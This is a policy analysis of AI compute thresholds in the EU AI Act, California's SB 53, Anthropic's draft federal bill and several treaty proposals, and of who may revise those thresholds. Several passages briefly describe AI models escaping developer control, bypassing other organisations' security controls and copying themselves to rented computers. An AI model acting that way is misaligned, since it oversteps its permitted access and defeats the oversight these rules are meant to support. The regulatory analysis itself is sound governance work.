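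## Where have the lines been drawn, and who may move them?

Most lawmakers who have set a compute threshold for general-purpose AI have chosen 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The thresholds in treaty proposals that would prohibit large training runs range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. In the EU, the developer of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP has to test it for systemic risks and report serious incidents, but the same model creates no duties under California's frontier AI law. Two of the treaty proposals would have banned the training run, and two others would have required a licence for it.

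### Laws and bills

The table compares the EU and Californian laws with a revoked US order and the policy framework Anthropic published in June 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* is the source for the financial tests in Anthropic's framework.

| Rule | Compute threshold | Further condition | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
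|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None, but the developer can contest the presumption | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | In force, with fines possible since August |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models, report critical incidents | In force |
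| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 | None | Tell the government about training plans, security and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Anthropic's framework | 10^25 | Over $500 million in AI revenue, or over $1 billion spent on AI research and development | Test for catastrophic risks, with a government power to block dangerous models | Proposal |

The EU's threshold creates a presumption that the developer can try to rebut. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and can argue that the model's characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. The Commission then accepts or rejects the argument. It doesn't have to prove that a model is dangerous before the duties begin.

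California's law mostly requires developers to publish and report information. They must report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, and penalties reach $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The EU can fine a company with $10 billion in turnover up to $300 million. California's duties are light partly because legislators wanted to learn more before going further. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that the law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks to inform later policy.

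New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that also rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's law also has a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks.

The EU therefore combines the lower threshold with the heavier duties, although a low threshold is easier to justify when the duties are light. The reasons are partly historical. When President Biden issued the executive order in October 2023, no known model had reached 10^26 FLOP, so the order was aimed at the next generation of models. EU negotiators settled on 10^25 that December, when GPT-4 was probably already above it. California kept the 10^26 threshold, which the executive order had made familiar,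 after the order was revoked.

#### The federal proposals

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, but two texts were under discussion in autumn 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Both would require outside evaluators to assess AI companies for catastrophic risk and would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026).

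Anthropic's draft uses compute to decide which models count as frontier, but a risk threshold to decide whether the government may block one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the Commerce Department would have to show a federal court a foreseeable and imminent risk that a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Hashim adds that the judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

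A company and a government whose estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 100 would therefore repeat their argument in court, although the judge's decision would at least bind them both.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the harm figures in the company's draft bill came directly from California law. In California the figures help determine whether a company must file a report, whereas in the draft they help determine whether the government can stop a model. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Cimino conceded that it was probably time to re-evaluate them.

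Cimino also defended a meaningful standard of proof, because a government could abuse the power to halt a model. Mowshowitz takes that danger seriously but would let the government block a model first and the developer challenge the order afterwards, since some AI failures can't be undone. Both positions are reasonable, but they respond to different fears, and a more precise harm figure wouldn't reconcile them.

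### Changing the duty and leaving the number alone

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed before the law passed, but its proposal left the compute threshold unchanged. Constantin reports that OpenAI wanted developers to improve cybersecurity throughout development and to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. These would be incidents in which a model could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

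That definition would probably have covered the Hugging Face hack. Nobody would have had to show that the hack caused an injury or made a catastrophe more likely, so a company and a regulator with very different estimates of the risk could agree that a report was due. But the definition might not cover a model that escaped onto the open internet and copied itself to rented computers, because that might not compromise anyone's confidential information.

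On 18 November, the Governor of California proposed much heavier duties for AI companies. The state would set baseline standards for all of them, in place of the companies' own, and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

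These are recommendations, but Governor Newsom has already signed two bills they could build on. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Standards that apply to every AI company would make the 10^26 FLOP threshold less important. Shutdown orders would reopen the dispute about risk, because an official would have to decide what counts as an emergency.

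### Why the treaty proposals differ a thousandfold

Koopmanschap and Barten collected the thresholds in eight sets of proposals for international agreements. Four focus on verification and don't specify a threshold, while the other four would prohibit training above a stated amount of compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets the lowest limit. Andrea Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* set the highest.

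| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Licensing or monitoring begins above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | – |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |

The dates of the proposals explain very little of the difference between their thresholds. All four are from 2025, and the cited version of *A Narrow Path* came out seven months before the report by Scher and colleagues. Algorithmic efficiency would have to improve about 140,000-fold a year to justify a thousandfold cut in the threshold in that time.

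How long an agreement is meant to last matters more. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades. If algorithms become two to ten times more efficient each year, a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP would take 10^24 after three to ten years. A low initial threshold would therefore work only for a time, and restricting research into better algorithms would help them more.

Different estimates of the overall chance of catastrophe don't explain much of the difference between the four proposals either, since all of them come from people who are very worried. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, so they would presumably want a halt whether the chance was 10% or 90%. They chose such a low compute threshold because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because setting the threshold too high would do far more damage than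 setting it too low.

The prohibitions differ mainly in purpose. The 10^24 limit is meant to freeze development roughly where it is. It is below the training compute of models that anyone can already download, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP). People could keep using those models, but nobody could train new ones on that scale. A limit of 10^27 was above every publicly known training run in 2025, so it would have left developers room to continue, subject to licensing.

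Comparing only the prohibitions also exaggerates the disagreement. A training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would be illegal under two of the proposals and need a licence under the other two. All four would therefore let some authority stop the run, but they differ on whether that authority should ever approve it.

Even the two proposals with the same numbers differ on computing speed. Koopmanschap and Barten list limits of 10^19 operations per second for *A Narrow Path* and 10^20 for *Keep the Future Human*. If the limit applied to a whole training run, reaching 10^27 FLOP would take at least three years under *A Narrow Path* and about four months under *Keep the Future Human*.

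Scher and colleagues hope some governments would back a halt because they fear mass unemployment, misuse or war, even if they don't expect AI to escape human control. But a government worried about unemployment might want a different limit from one worried about extinction, and would have less reason to keep its limit in place for decades.

### Is 10^25 too low?

The argument over Anthropic's draft bill is also about where to set the compute threshold. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote in October that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies". But he thought the draft as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November, he added that leading models are near 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed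 threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports the argument that well-funded companies could absorb the cost more easily than small ones.

The word "eventually" matters to the argument because computing is getting cheaper. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law-review article, cites a projection that the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. A 10^25 FLOP run would then cost about $3 million. If testing and paperwork cost $2 million per model, they would add about two-thirds to the cost of that run, but less than 1% to the cost of a $300 million run.

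Sacks's figure for leading models is less certain. As of September, the largest publicly known training run was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. More importantly, a model trained with a hundredth of the compute isn't necessarily far behind in ability. Anthropic's best argument is that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss most of the Claude models it released in 2026.

Anthropic's framework also addresses the complaint about small developers. A start-up that trained a model with 10^25 FLOP would be exempt unless it also had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. In August, Dario Amodei similarly argued that Anthropic's policy proposals constrain frontier companies and favour smaller competitors, according to 第一财经's Chinese news report *冲刺IPO前夕，Anthropic CEO首次公开回应监管质疑* (2026).

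A bill that kept those money tests would largely protect start-ups, but it would not protect every company far from the frontier. An established software company with $600 million in AI revenue could cross the compute threshold with one fairly ordinary model. Sacks's argument is therefore stronger for medium-sized and large companies outside the frontier than for the small developers he mentions.

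Both sides may be right about the models they have in mind. Some models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP are among the best, and others are well behind. No compute threshold in that range can cover all of the first group without covering some of the second. A compromise of 3 × 10^25 might work, but Anthropic hasn't published compute totals for individual Claude models, so outsiders can't tell which ones it would cover. Publishing those totals would do more to settle this part of the dispute than another estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

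### Who gets to change the number?

Arnold and colleagues point out that a fixed threshold can become too low and too high at once. Somebody therefore has to be able to change it, and the procedure for doing so affects who wins the next dispute over where it should be set.

#### Delegated acts and agency rules

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms or hardware have improved. The Commission adopts the change itself through a legal measure called a delegated act. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block the act by objecting, normally within three months. The Commission therefore has most of the discretion, and by April 2026 it had not committed to an update.

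The Commission can change the threshold without estimating the chance of catastrophe, but it has to decide whether to raise or lower it. The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. That suggests raising the threshold as training runs grow, but officials who wanted to keep covering a fixed level of capability would have to lower it. They can hardly choose between these aims without a view on which models are dangerous, so they would still face some of the dispute about risk.

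The US executive order gave the commerce secretary similar discretion to replace the 10^26 figure. But because the scheme rested on a president's order, the next president could revoke it without Congress's approval.

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty run by an executive council, with the United States and China as its first members. They want few parties to have a say in changes, so that the agreement can adapt quickly. If both governments had to consent to a change, a disagreement would leave the threshold where it was, while better algorithms would let developers build more capable models below it. Deadlock over lowering the threshold would therefore favour the less worried government.

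#### Advice to a legislature

California considered letting officials update its legal definitions and decided against it. The bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year by regulation, according to the digest on LegiPlex, a legislation database. An early version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer. The California State Assembly analysis lists the removal of that power among several changes made to address opposition.

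Under SB 53, the California Department of Technology must recommend updates to the legislature every year, beginning in 2027 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The department can draw attention to a problem, but legislators can ignore its advice. If they consider an update, the whole dispute about risk can return, and anyone else with an interest in the bill can press for changes. For example, while SB 53 was before the legislature, its revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns. This moved developers with $200 million in revenue below the threshold, although they were no less dangerous than before.

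Anthropic's draft would leave even more to legislators. Hashim reports that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and that with state laws overridden, only Congress could strengthen the rules. Anthropic has since said it will revise the draft to make clearer that states keep an important role, including in setting standards for evaluators. A legislature is the most legitimate place to argue about acceptable risk, but an annual debate is slow when leading models change every few months.

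#### Automatic indexing

A law can also adjust a threshold by formula. This is easy for dollar amounts, and Anthropic (2026) adjusts one in its framework for inflation. No major AI law adjusts its compute threshold by formula, but California's vetoed bill would have had a similar effect by accident. It covered new models only if training took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million, so once $100 million could buy more than 10^26 FLOP, the effective compute threshold would have risen as prices fell.

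At the projected price for 2029, $100 million would buy about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so the cost test would by then have more than tripled the bill's effective compute threshold without a vote. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* reports that Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 with just under 10^26 FLOP for a few tens of millions of dollars, which means the two tests were already diverging by early 2025.

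Indexing moves discretion from the officials who would revise a threshold to whoever writes the formula. Nobody has to argue about risk again, but the threshold can move the wrong way. The compute threshold implied by a cost test rises as chips get cheaper, even if better algorithms mean that the same money buys a much more dangerous model. A formula that lowered the threshold as algorithms improved would avoid this problem, but someone would have to measure the improvement. Credible estimates range from twofold to tenfold a year, so the parties could end up arguing about the rate instead of the risk.

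#### A line relative to the frontier

A rule can cover any model close enough to the current best instead of setting a numerical threshold. According to 第一财经, the Trump administration favours something like this for open-weight models. Its plan would require frontier models to be tested before deployment, and open-weight models to undergo the same testing once their capabilities approached the frontier.

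A relative compute threshold could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest known run. The threshold would now be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, between the two figures that Sacks and Anthropic dispute. It would rise to 10^26 if somebody disclosed a run of 10^27. The leading developer could therefore raise the threshold and release its smaller rivals from their duties by training and announcing a larger model.

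The parties wouldn't have to debate risk at each revision, because they would already have done so when they decided that the models nearest the frontier deserved attention rather than older ones.

#### Compute first, then tests

In a two-stage design, compute is only a first filter, as Heim and Koessler recommend, and test results determine which duties apply. The exact compute threshold therefore matters less.

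In the earlier invented example, 10 models were above 10^26 FLOP, three of them dangerous, and 40 were above 10^25 FLOP, four of them dangerous. Suppose testing a model still costs $2 million, full safeguards cost $20 million, and the tests flag eight models, including all four dangerous ones.

| Design | Models that need full safeguards | Dangerous models covered | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
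| Safeguards for every model above 10^26 FLOP | 10 | 3 | $200 million |
| Safeguards for every model above 10^25 FLOP | 40 | 4 | $800 million |
| Tests above 10^25 FLOP, safeguards if flagged | 8 | 4 | $240 million |

The two-stage design covers one more dangerous model than the 10^26 threshold and costs $40 million more. It also addresses much of Sacks's objection, since the developer of a harmless model pays $2 million instead of $20 million. But it depends on the tests being accurate. If they missed two of the four dangerous models, the two-stage design would cover fewer of them than the 10^26 threshold does.

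Capability measures shift discretion to the testers and to whoever chooses the tests. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but could certify themselves, and the AI company could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Hashim reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act would set standards and licensing requirements for evaluators, which would give whoever issues the licences more influence over the results.

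How often the dispute about risk returns depends on how the law words the second stage. If the law names a test, the parties argue about risk only when they choose or replace that test. They argue about it for every model if a duty begins when an evaluator finds a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", the phrase in Anthropic's framework.
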